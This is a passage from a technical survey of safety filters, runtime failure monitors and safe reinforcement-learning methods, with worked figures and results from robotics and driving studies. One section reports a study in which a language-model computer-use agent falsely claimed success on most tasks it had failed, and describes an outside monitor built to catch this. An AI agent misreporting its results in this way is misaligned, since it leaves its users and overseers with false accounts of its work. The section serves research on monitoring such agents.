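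They compared three ways of using examples labelled safe or unsafe: training a classifier on the latent representation of the already trained world model, training the world model itself on the labels, and training a separate image encoder for the filter. All three filters had a permitted error of 2%.

| Filter reads | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted, block collisions only | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
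|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's latent | 1.8% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| Latent trained jointly on safety labels | 2.1% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters kept close to the 2% limit. But the first could barely detect the block, so it accepted 15% of the actions that the block made unsafe. Its overall error rate stayed within 2% because most unsafe actions involved a wall. A designer should therefore check the error rate separately for each kind of failure that matters.

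The guarantee does not limit how many safe actions the filter refuses, and these refusals can keep the planner from reaching its goals. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but the ball hit something in 48% of all episodes. The filter with its own encoder cut collisions to 7% of episodes without reducing the share of goals reached. The other two filters kept the planner from reaching most goals. A stricter limit on error leads to more refusals of safe actions. With a permitted error of 0.2%, the filter on the world model's latent refused 67% of safe actions and the one with its own encoder refused 28%.

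Mootz and colleagues attribute the difference to the information each latent leaves out. If a safe and an unsafe situation produce nearly the same latent, a filter has to treat them alike. They grouped similar latents and actions into cells and measured the share of safe actions that fell in the same cell as an unsafe one. This share was at least 94% for the first two designs and about 45% for the separate encoder. A filter that makes one decision per cell would have to refuse at least that share of safe actions to catch every unsafe one in the data. The share depends on cell size (with twice as many cells, the separate encoder's falls to 37%), so it is better for ranking designs than for predicting how many safe actions a filter would refuse.

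The filters were calibrated on random actions, but a planner proposes different ones, so the 2% limit does not strictly cover the runs with the planner. The paper leaves extending the limit to those runs for future work.

### When interventions change the states

Each time a filter replaces an action, the machine reaches states it would not otherwise have reached, and the calibration examples may not represent those states.

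A larger safety margin can make a system less safe if it hands control to a backup policy in states that policy has not learned to handle. Tabbara and colleagues saw this in the overtaking task. They collected calibration data with a threshold of zero, then raised each network's threshold by its measured overestimate. The worst network's filter then switched to its backup policy while the other cars were still far away, although that policy had been trained mostly in states where a crash was near. This filter had 11 failures in 50 runs, compared with 1 for the best network's filter and 23 with no filter. Stricter settings did not steadily reduce failures, although with 50 runs per setting some of the variation is chance.

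They also combined the five networks into one filter, which lets the original controller continue if at least one network rates its action as safe after subtracting that network's cushion. Otherwise the backup policy with the highest rating takes over. The combination failed in 2 of 50 runs, close to the best single network and better than the average of about 4. A designer with enough test runs could pick the best network instead, but the combination doesn't require knowing which one that is.

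Choosing the highest of five ratings weakens the calibration. Each cushion is too small 6% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the five is too small can be as high as 30%.

For this reason, the method has a second stage that tests the complete system. The tester runs it from $N$ fresh starting states and counts the $k$ runs that fail. A beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$ then describes the uncertainty about the share of safe runs. With 2 failures in 50, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 12%. This figure includes the effects of the filter's interventions because they occurred during the test runs. Changing the policy, the threshold or the starting conditions requires a new test.

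### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Adaptive conformal inference updates the threshold as the system runs, so the data need not all come from one fixed source. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply it to learned safety values under the name ACoFi. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It records the value $Q$ that the network gives the chosen action.
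2. After the action, it uses the new observation to compute an updated value $R$ for the same action.
3. It stores the overestimate, $\max(Q - R, 0)$.
4. It subtracts a cushion from the value of the next proposed action. The cushion is the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of the stored overestimates.
5. It allows the action only if the reduced value is still high enough, and otherwise switches to the learned safe policy.

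The level $\alpha_t$ changes after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest overestimate was larger than the cushion and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which makes the cushion larger, and a step without an error raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. These changes cancel out on average when one step in five is an error. After a long series of errors, the cushion becomes infinite and the filter switches to the safe policy regardless of the network's rating.

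The average error rate over $T$ steps then differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \lambda}{\lambda T}$$

If $\alpha_1$ starts at 0.2, this equals $17/T$. It allows a deviation of 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000, so the guarantee is weak for short runs.

The guarantee also concerns the consistency of the network's own estimates. An error occurs when the network's later value is much lower than its earlier one, and the limit applies to actions that lead to states the network rates as unsafe. If the network overrates every state on the way to a collision, the program records no error until the measured margin drops, which may be too late. Huriot and colleagues acknowledge that the method also doesn't certify that the learned safe policy is safe. They choose that policy because the network rates its actions highest, so it can reflect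 the network's mistakes.

A simulated driving experiment with image inputs compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. The table counts steps on which the learned value was negative, not collisions.

| Controller | Steps rated unsafe | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no filter | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
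| ACoFi, target 20% | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, target 10% | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

At the 20% target, the car took about a quarter as many unsafe steps with the adaptive filter as with the fixed one, and made the same progress on the task. The comparison is reasonable because Huriot and colleagues had picked the fixed threshold for its balance of safety and progress. But with either filter, the car reached about four-fifths fewer goals than it did without one.

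### Choosing a response

Take the car heading for a wall at 20 metres per second again, with brakes of 8 metres per second squared. A response that begins after a delay $t_d$ and brakes at rate $b$ needs an alarm at a distance of at least

$$d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The delays in the table are illustrative.

| Response | Delay | Braking | Latest alarm | Time to impact at current speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
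| Automatic full braking | 0.1 s | 8 m/s² | 27 m | 1.4 s |
| Automatic gentle fallback | 0.1 s | 5 m/s² | 42 m | 2.1 s |
| Attentive driver | 1.5 s | 8 m/s² | 55 m | 2.8 s |
| Person called from another task | 8 s | 8 m/s² | 185 m | 9.3 s |

**Switching to a fallback policy** is the simplest automatic response. The filter needs only one score per action, but the threshold has to match the fallback. At 35 metres, a filter calibrated on full braking would raise no alarm, although the gentle fallback could no longer prevent a crash. Actions in the calibration data should therefore be labelled unsafe if the fallback that will take over can't recover from them. Mootz and colleagues label their data this way. They also checked 2,500 simulated braking manoeuvres, and in all of them the ball came to rest without a later collision.

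**Correcting the action** means changing it as little as possible. One common rule, a control barrier function, limits how much of the margin a single action may use up. Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall, 5 metres more than it needs to stop, and each action may use at most a tenth of that spare distance, or 0.5 metres. Coasting for 0.1 seconds would use 2 metres, so the car has to brake at about 6 metres per second squared or harder, and the filter chooses the gentlest braking allowed. The car then slows gradually instead of coasting until the last moment and braking fully. However, the filter needs an accurate estimate of how the margin changes with small changes in the action, and a learned value can be accurate for the state without providing one.

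**Stopping** suits a machine that is safe at rest, such as a robot arm over an empty table. A drone can't safely switch off its motors in the air, and a program that stops halfway through moving files may leave them in a worse state. Even where stopping is safe, each false alarm ends a task that would have succeeded.

**Calling a person** needs by far the longest warning. At 185 metres from the wall, almost any policy still has time to brake by itself, so most alarms at that distance would be unnecessary. A practical system uses two thresholds, an early one that alerts the person and a late one that triggers automatic braking if nobody has responded.

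### Acting while recovery is still possible

A monitor can predict a failure correctly and still be too late. In one simulated flight of a quadrotor in strong wind, reported in *RAYA* (Mahajan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the predictor signalled danger after 0.75 seconds. Only 0.1 seconds later, a filter that corrected the controller's chosen actions first found no correction within the motors' limits. The aircraft failed at 5.45 seconds, 4.7 seconds after the warning.

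RAYA's predictor is a network that estimates the lowest margin over a fixed recovery period:

$$y_t = \min_{0 \le j \le H} m_{t+j}$$

Here $m_t$ is the margin at step $t$ and $H$ is the length of the period. Mahajan and colleagues train the network on recordings of simulated runs, using only signals available on board, such as tilt, vertical speed and unused motor power. They then subtract an offset from its output, chosen on separate runs to reduce false-safe predictions.

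RAYA uses the predicted margin during planning rather than to reject the controller's choice afterwards. The controller repeatedly plans a short sequence of moves and carries out only the first, and RAYA makes it avoid plans with a low predicted margin. When the margin shrinks, a second learned component reduces the weight the controller gives to following its route and increases the weight on keeping the aircraft level. The motor limits and other fixed constraints still apply.

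The table shows the share of simulated runs without a failure, based on 4,200 quadrotor runs per controller and 3,000 runs of a small racing car on slippery patches.

| Use of the predicted margin | Quadrotor | Car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| Corrects the action after planning | 34.5% | 39.4% |
| Enters the planning | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| Enters the planning and shifts priorities | 40.8% | 48.7% |

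With the same predictor, planning with the margin gained the quadrotor about 3 points, while correcting actions afterwards barely helped. Most of the car's gain came from letting it drive somewhat slower and follow its route less accurately. The rates are low throughout because the tests included many conditions that no controller could survive.

Mahajan and colleagues also flew a 35-gram quadrotor in the wind of two fans, with either an extra weight or one motor weakened by 40%. RAYA completed all ten missions, though the aircraft touched the floor once and recovered. Three other controllers each flew ten missions and completed none. For the controller that corrected actions afterwards, 93% of attempted corrections were impossible with the extra weight and 98% with the weak motor. No flight tested a controller that planned with the margin but kept its priorities fixed, so the results do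 not show which of the two changes mattered more. The results are survival rates, so they also do not measure how often the predictor raises a false alarm.

### Predicting failures of robot policies

Policies that learn from demonstrations often have no margin function and few recorded failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built a monitor called FIPER that needs only successful runs. It combines two scores:

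- One measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. A network learns to copy the outputs of another network, which has fixed random weights, on images from successful runs. On unfamiliar images the copy is poor.
- The other measures how undecided the policy is. FIPER samples many possible action sequences and computes their entropy. Unlike a variance score, this stays low when the policy has a few clear options.

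FIPER adds up each of its two scores over the most recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape. They compared several kinds of threshold and averaged the results over permitted false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%. Detection time is the share of the maximum run length that has passed when FIPER raises the alarm, averaged over the failures it caught.

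| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms on successful runs | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate percentile at each time step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Conformal band over the whole run | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| One constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |

The first row shows FIPER's main setting, where the false-alarm rate is far above the permitted rate. Römer and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover this threshold. The threshold allows a certain share of successful runs to exceed the limit at each step, and a run has many steps. The thresholds in the other two rows have a guarantee, but only for runs under the same conditions as the calibration runs. The tests also included successful runs with changed block sizes, target positions and starting poses, which probably explains much of the excess. On the real tasks, calibration used just 10 successful runs, which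 is too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11.

Requiring both scores to be high also makes FIPER miss some failures. When a policy is confidently wrong, entropy is again low, so FIPER raises no alarm however strange the images are. Raising an alarm when either score is high catches 93% of failures with the constant threshold, but it also causes false alarms in 57% of successful runs.

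*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on recorded failures as well as successes. The monitor has a detector, which scores the current camera image, and a predictor, which takes the image and the policy's upcoming actions and estimates how the detector would score the result. The monitor raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. The training data need no label for the moment when a run went wrong, because the target score in a failed run rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

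ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 80% across four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark, compared with 77% for FIPER. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so 80% could mean 90% detection with 30% false alarms or 70% detection with 10% false alarms. ReAP also raised alarms earlier, on average 0.41 of the way through a run compared with 0.60 for FIPER, counting a missed failure as 1. When Liu and colleagues gave ReAP's predictor actions from a different run of the same task, balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67% in one of the four settings, so the predictor does use the proposed actions. ReAP again averaged 80% on three real tasks. The predictor added about 14 milliseconds to each policy decision, short enough to check an action before the robot starts it.

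Neither study tested whether an alarm could have prevented the failure. On the real robot, Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms without acting on them. Detection time is measured from the start of the run, so an alarm at 0.3 is early only if the robot can still recover then. If a cup slipped from the gripper at 0.2, for example, an alarm at 0.3 would be too late.

### Alarms for computer-use agents

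Computer-use agents, which are language-model agents that operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, often claim success on tasks they have failed. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied an agent built on Qwen3.7-plus on 361 desktop tasks. It failed 71 of them and claimed success at the end of 64 of those failures.

CURA is a monitor that watches the agent from outside. At each step it combines six signals, which include the amount of text the agent writes, phrases such as "different approach" in its reasoning, and how far the next screen differs from what successful runs would lead one to expect. The combined score $S_t$ feeds a running total:

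$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

The alarm sounds when $W_t$ reaches a threshold, which is 16.97 for a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%. One odd step is not enough to trigger it, but a run that scores 3 at every step triggers it at the seventh step. Kumar and colleagues choose the threshold by starting high and lowering it as long as a statistical test on held-out successful runs gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is within the limit.

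| Permitted false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures detected | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 steps |

The stricter rows show longer warnings because higher thresholds catch mainly long runs in which the agent is obviously struggling, and these runs have more steps left after the alarm. Within any given run, a higher threshold always delays the alarm. The warning is also measured from the alarm to the end of the run, and an agent may have deleted the wrong file well before the run ends.

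A simpler alarm based only on the amount of text detected 34% of failures at a similar false-alarm rate, so much of CURA's success comes from the fact that failing runs tend to be long. CURA detected 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, 22% in browser tasks and none in media-player or document tasks, where the agent typically finished quickly and confidently with a wrong result. The certificate limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee any level of detection. It also applies to only one agent at a time, and when Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled.

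Kumar and colleagues compared two responses to an alarm. With a threshold that gave about 10% false alarms, stopping the agent reduced the text it generated by 28%, but also cut the share of tasks fully solved from 80% to 72%. Handing over to a supervisor worked better. In new attempts at 70 of the failed tasks, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, took over whenever the alarm sounded. It stepped in during 38 attempts, and 23 tasks succeeded. They acknowledge that 13 of those successes are consistent with ordinary variation between attempts, and they did not test interventions at random moments, so the benefit of the alarm's timing remains unproven.

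As with the live supervisors in the retail simulation, most alarms would be false if the agent were more reliable. At the 10% setting, about 30 of 49 alarms were correct. If only 1 task in 100 failed, about 1 alarm in 16 would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

### How many alarms a person can handle

The 5% of decisions with the riskiest scores preceded an estimated 47% of one Beamrider agent's losses. But if a robot makes ten decisions a second, flagging 5% of them produces 30 warnings a minute, or one every two seconds, which is too many for a person to assess.

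A dangerous situation usually lasts for many decisions, so the program can group most of these flags into episodes. It opens an alarm at the first flag and closes it once the score has stayed on the safe side of the threshold for, say, two seconds. If a typical episode contains 15 flags, the operator gets 2 alarms a minute. If each alarm needs 20 seconds of attention, a single robot still takes up 40 seconds of the operator's time every minute.

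Starting from the number of alarms the operator can handle makes more sense. Suppose one person watches ten robots and can deal with 12 alarms an hour, or 1.2 per robot. With 15 flags per alarm, that allows 18 flagged decisions per robot out of 36,000 an hour. The threshold should then flag 0.05% of decisions, a hundredth of the original share. The designer has to check how many failures the monitor still catches at that setting.

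The false-alarm limit should apply to whole runs or hours of operation instead of single decisions. A monitor that wrongly flags one decision in 10,000 has a 45% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a ten-minute run, if its errors are independent. Conformal calibration can set a limit for whole runs directly. The tester records the highest danger score in each of 199 successful runs and uses the 10th highest of those scores as the threshold. By the same ranking argument as before, a new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm.

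Waiting for several suspicious steps in a row also reduces false alarms. Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores over recent steps removed many of the false alarms that single-step scores caused and delayed detection only slightly. Any delay shortens the warning time, however. At 20 metres per second, the car travels another 6 metres while the system waits for three more decisions.

A shared operator adds a further delay. If 12 alarms an hour arrive at random and each takes 20 seconds to handle, the operator is busy 6.7% of the time, so about one alarm in 15 has to wait. If two robots run into the same patch of ice or lose the same network connection, their alarms arrive at the same time and the waits are longer. An automatic fallback has to keep each robot safe until the operator is free.

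## Using margins while a policy is being trained

A safety filter changes what the machine does, and during training it also changes what the policy learns, because the agent learns from the actions it carries out. Designers use margins and criticality scores at this stage to limit which actions the agent tries, constrain the policy it searches for, penalise passing close to failure, and choose the time horizon for each update.

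### Limiting what the agent tries

An agent that starts by acting randomly fails often, and a walking robot may break long before it learns to walk. A safety critic can reject the most dangerous actions, but it must first learn from failures, so the designer has to decide where those failures happen.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, put them in a separate first stage where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. Their method, SQRL, works as follows:

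1. The agent practises an easier version of the task. At regular intervals it records fresh episodes, which train a critic to estimate the discounted probability of failure.
2. In this stage the agent favours actions whose estimated risk is just below a limit $\epsilon$, so that the critic gets examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe.
3. On the real task, the agent samples several actions from its policy, discards those with a risk above $\epsilon$, and chooses among the rest according to the policy's preferences.
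4. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

In simulation, a four-legged robot using SQRL practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster speed, and a robot trained with a standard algorithm without the critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the fall rate was 1%. These figures exclude failures in the first stage, so the method is worthwhile only if those failures do little harm.

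Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, omit the first stage. Their critic is trained to overestimate risk. Each update fits the usual recursion for failure probability, but also raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried therefore gets a high risk estimate. The agent redraws its action up to 100 times, stopping when the estimated risk is below a threshold. If no action meets the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

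The threshold depends on how often the agent has just failed:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - f)$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted failure rate and $f$ is the failure rate in the previous batch of episodes. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\chi = 0.03$, an $f$ of 1% gives a threshold of 0.0002. An $f$ of 5% gives −0.0002. No probability can be that low, so the agent takes the lowest-risk action every time until it fails less often.

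Across five simulated tasks, the method cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, and earned similar or higher reward. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues set $\chi$ to zero, it still failed quite a few times because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes. Some failures are unavoidable in this setting, since the agent learns about danger only from a signal that it has failed.

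Both methods choose among actions that the task policy proposes, so neither helps when all of those actions are unsafe. Recovery RL, from the same period, adds a recovery policy that learns only to avoid failure. When the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's proposed action is too high, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy still learns as if its proposed action had been carried out.

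### Which policy the critic should assume

Before rating an action, a critic needs an assumption about who acts next. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, argue that Recovery RL makes the wrong one. Its critic estimates the risk if the task policy continues with the recovery policy standing by, so actions can look dangerous because of what the task policy might do later. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe the critic as rating the task policy alone, which would make the problem worse.)

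The car is 45 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Early in training, its task policy never brakes. A critic that assumes this policy will stay in control predicts a crash after any action, so it rejects every action. But if a competent backup policy takes over after one more step of coasting, the car has 43 metres to stop and needs only 25, so the step is safe and the agent can learn from it.

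RECREG's critic makes the second assumption. It accepts an action at step $t$ if

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{this action, then the backup policy}) < \epsilon_t, \qquad \sum_t \epsilon_t \le \epsilon$$

The limits for individual steps add up to the permitted risk for the whole run. If the permitted risk is 5% over 100 steps, equal shares allow 0.05% per step, which is usually too cautious. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also keep a running budget, from which they deduct only the risk of failing on the next step. They prove that total risk stays within $\epsilon$ for any task policy, as long as the backup policy is safe enough from the starting states.

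The proof also requires correct probabilities. If the designer knows them, the agent is safe from its first episode, but if the agent has to estimate them, the guarantee begins only after it has tried every action in every state many times. The required number of trials grows with $(H/\epsilon')^2$, where $H$ is how many steps ahead the method checks and $\epsilon'$ is a tolerance below the step limit. With $H = 20$ and $\epsilon' = 0.01$, this factor is 4 million, and the bound multiplies it by the number of states. These trials include the dangerous actions, so the guarantee doesn't cover failures that occur while the agent is learning which actions are dangerous.

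RECREG can also enforce rules that depend on the past. In one test on the Atari game Seaquest, the rule is that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The state doesn't show how long ago the pickup happened, so the exact form of the method adds a counter to the state.

In small grid worlds and similar tasks, RECREG reached its target safety probability in almost all cases, and most exceptions were in the larger tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli measured this over the last 100 episodes of training, so the result reflects how safe the agent had become, not how often it failed earlier in training. On Seaquest, a version of RECREG with neural networks earned more reward than two other safe-learning methods and kept the violation rate low. This version's safety guarantee holds only if the learned model of the game is accurate.

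### Constraining the policy

A filter changes actions one at a time. A constraint instead defines which policies count as solutions. The usual one limits the expected total cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t)\Big] \le l$$

where $c(s_t)$ is the cost of the state at step $t$, for example 1 for a violation. Suppose the limit is 25 violations per episode, ignoring the discount. A policy that violates the rule on all 1,000 steps of one episode in 40, and never otherwise, meets it exactly.

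Reachability-constrained learning, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the safety value to set a different goal in each state:

- Where failure is avoidable ($V(s) \ge 0$), maximise the return among policies that never fail from there ($V^\pi(s) \ge 0$).
- Where it is unavoidable ($V(s) < 0$), ignore the return and maximise $V^\pi(s)$, the lowest margin ahead.

The second goal matters for the car 30 metres from the wall at 25 metres per second. The car will crash whether or not it brakes, so a penalty of 1 per crash doesn't favour braking. Maximising the lowest margin makes the car brake fully, which lowers the impact speed from 25 to 12 metres per second.

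Many policies output one preferred action with random variation around it. If an obstacle is straight ahead, steering left and steering right may both be safe, but a policy that prefers the average of the two will hit it. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses a diffusion policy, which starts from a random action and adjusts it over several steps, so it can end at either safe choice.

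A network learns the direction of each adjustment from two critics, $Q_r$ for return and $Q$ for the safety value:

$$\text{direction} = \begin{cases} \alpha\,\nabla_a Q_r(s,a) & \text{if } V(s) \ge 0 \text{ and } Q(s,a) \ge 0 \\ \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a) & \text{if } V(s) < 0 \end{cases}$$

The gradient $\nabla_a$ points towards actions with a higher value, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the adjustment. The policy moves towards higher return when failure is avoidable and towards a larger margin otherwise. If the state is safe but the action is not, the theory gives no direction for the adjustment, and the program handles the case separately.

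The method estimates $V(s)$ by having the critic rate a sampled action and several random variations of it, then taking the highest rating. This may miss the action the critic would rate highest, which makes the state look less safe than it is by the critic's own ratings. But the critic can still be too optimistic. Li and colleagues prove that if its error never exceeds some bound, raising both thresholds from zero to that bound prevents false-safe decisions. They kept the thresholds at zero in their experiments because they had no such bound.

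The experiments compared the method with four others on two simulated robots with speed limits. The cost is the number of steps per episode in which the robot exceeds its speed limit, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Safety goal | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | Expected cost of at most 25 | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
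| ALGD | Expected cost of at most 25 | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
| RESPO | Reachability | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| RAC | Reachability | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| Safe Score Matching | Reachability | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

Safe Score Matching had the lowest cost on both tasks and competitive reward. CAL and ALGD trained against a limit of 25, so part of the difference in cost reflects the methods' different objectives. More worryingly, in two of the five HalfCheetah runs of RAC, Yu and colleagues' own method, the robot broke the speed limit at almost every step. A constraint that formally permits no violations can still fail if the learned critic used to enforce it is inaccurate.

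The two tasks are also fairly easy tests of safety, because a robot going too fast can usually slow down. On three flight-control tasks, Safe Score Matching had the best or nearly the best task performance. On the hardest two, the states it classified as safe were actually safe more often than those of any other method. On the third, where a small quadrotor follows a circle close to its altitude limits, Safe Score Matching classified the fewest states as safe, and RESPO was more accurate. Some of the overall gain may come from the diffusion policy rather than the constraint. In a separate test with an ordinary cost limit, a diffusion policy earned more reward at lower cost than a standard policy.

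### Rewarding clearance

Changing the reward is simpler because it needs no safety critic. The usual choice is a penalty for each collision, which does not depend on how closely the machine passes an obstacle. If each step is also penalized, the shortest path scores best, and it runs along the obstacle's surface.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* tests a penalty that starts before contact. The simulated arm has to pass two pillars that it can't observe, so it learns their usual positions from the reward. At a clearance of $d$ from a pillar, each step costs an extra

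$$1.5\left(\frac{80 - d}{80}\right)^2$$

with $d$ in millimetres, and nothing beyond 80 millimetres. At 40 millimetres, that is 0.375 per step, compared with 0.2 for a collision and 0.05 for the step itself.

During training, the pillars had a radius of 30 millimetres for every policy. The table shows how often the policies reached the goal without a collision when the pillars were larger.

| Reward | Clearance in training | 30 mm pillars | 40 mm pillars | 55 mm pillars |
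|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty of 0.2 and clearance penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

With pillars of the original size, the first and last policies succeed about equally often. The difference in their clearance shows only when the pillars are larger. Multiplying the collision penalty by 50 helped in only some training runs, while the clearance penalty worked in all 30.

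The policy follows the same path when the pillars are larger, so each extra millimetre of radius removes a millimetre of clearance. At the largest size, 22.9 mm of the original 47.9 mm remain. The designer therefore has to choose a buffer larger than any change they expect. The wider path was about 19% longer, and the policy missed more of the goals at the far edge of the workspace.

The result is strong for this task but narrow, because the pillars stayed in nearly the same place throughout and the arm could pass through them. The study also didn't include the obvious alternative of training with pillars of many sizes, which might produce a similar buffer without a new reward term.

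### Directing updates with criticality

Criticality can also speed up learning. After each action, many algorithms update its estimated value towards the rewards of the next $n$ steps plus the estimated value of the state reached:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;+\; \gamma^n Q(s_{t+n}, a_{t+n})$$

With $n = 1$, information about a distant reward moves back one state at a time. A large $n$ moves it back faster, but the rewards then depend on every choice the agent made along the way, including random exploratory ones.

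Spielberg and Azaria's algorithm chooses $n$ separately for each state. It adds up the criticality scores, each between 0 and 1, of the states that follow, and stops when the total reaches 1. On a stretch of road with no choices, every state scores 0, so the update looks ahead to the next junction, which scores 1 because a different choice there could change the outcome. If every state scores 0.3, the update looks four steps ahead.

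Spielberg and Azaria tested their new algorithm on a tree of long roads. One branch gives no reward at its first junction but leads to the best final reward, 7, while the other gives 1 at its first junction. Ordinary one-step learning took about 6,000 episodes to find the best route, because it favoured the immediate reward while the value of the final reward was still propagating back to the start. The new algorithm took about 1,000. They also report that it outperformed standard algorithms in Pong and a shooting game.

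In the road test, the researchers supplied an exact criticality score, which is rarely available. They suggest estimating it from the variance of the agent's $Q$ values, but if these all start equal, every state scores zero at first. The algorithm would then update each state only at the end of the episode, until the values begin to differ. SCRIM's weighting of demonstrations and *CARL*'s choice of where to restart runs also depend on a good score. All three methods direct effort to decisions that matter, but none stops the agent from failing while it learns.

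### How critics go wrong as the policy improves

A critic learns from failures, and a policy produces fewer of them as it becomes more successful. If the critic trains on the latest 1,000 episodes, a policy that fails 20% of the time supplies 200 failures, while one that fails 0.5% of the time supplies 5. The critic's estimates may then drift in the states where a mistake is dangerous, because the agent rarely visits them. SQRL prefers actions just below the risk limit, so the critic continues to receive some examples near the boundary.

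Keeping all the old failures causes a different problem. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a careful action early in training may have come just before a reckless one. A critic trained on such data learns to rate both actions as dangerous, and still rates the careful one that way after the policy has improved. They therefore train the critic only on episodes in which its limit was already restricting the agent.

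A margin can also become outdated and overstate safety. Suppose a critic learned from a policy that starts braking 50 metres from the wall. If further training teaches the policy to wait until 20 metres, the critic still rates 45 metres as safe, although the car will now crash. SQRL's published procedure for the second stage updates the policy but not the critic. Its safety proof assumes that the first stage covered every state and action the agent will meet later, which is doubtful for a robot that has since learned to run faster. RECREG's critic is less affected because its estimates assume that the backup policy takes over, whatever the task policy has learned, but it can still become outdated if the backup policy or the machine changes.

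Too much caution can stop learning. In a test where a robot hand had to turn a cube, SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method but turned it less well than the standard algorithm. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that stricter limits slowed learning. In the pillar study, doubling the weight of the clearance penalty kept 3 of 10 policies from learning to reach the goal.

A filter's false alarms can also persist. If the critic wrongly rejects an action, the agent never tries it and so never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method seems particularly prone to this, since it raises the estimated risk of an action the policy favours and lowers it only when that action appears in the data.

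### Whether training behind a filter costs performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce the performance a policy eventually reaches. The filter allows any action that keeps the system inside the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever. It replaces any other action with one that keeps the system inside the kernel.

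The main argument is that the filtered system behaves safely whatever the policy proposes, so some safe policy could produce the same behaviour. The filter also leaves every safe policy unchanged. The two sets of behaviours are therefore the same, and so is the best return. An algorithm that finds the best policy in the filtered environment has found the best safe policy in the original one.

The proof assumes that:

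- the filter is perfect, so it blocks every action that leaves the viability kernel and no others;
- every training episode starts in a state where safety is possible;
- the dynamics, the rewards and the filter don't change over time, and rewards are bounded;
- the same filter runs when the policy is in use.

The first assumption rules out over-cautious filters by definition. If a filter requires 40 metres of stopping distance where 25 would do, the agent learns the best behaviour that keeps 40 metres, which may be worse than the best behaviour that keeps 25. The result also describes what the agent eventually learns, not how long learning takes.

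Experiments by Oh and colleagues suggest that imperfect filters can still work well. A simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came safely to a stop. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on either task, and its final return matched or exceeded that of two methods without a filter. A filter that relied on a learned safety value allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method.

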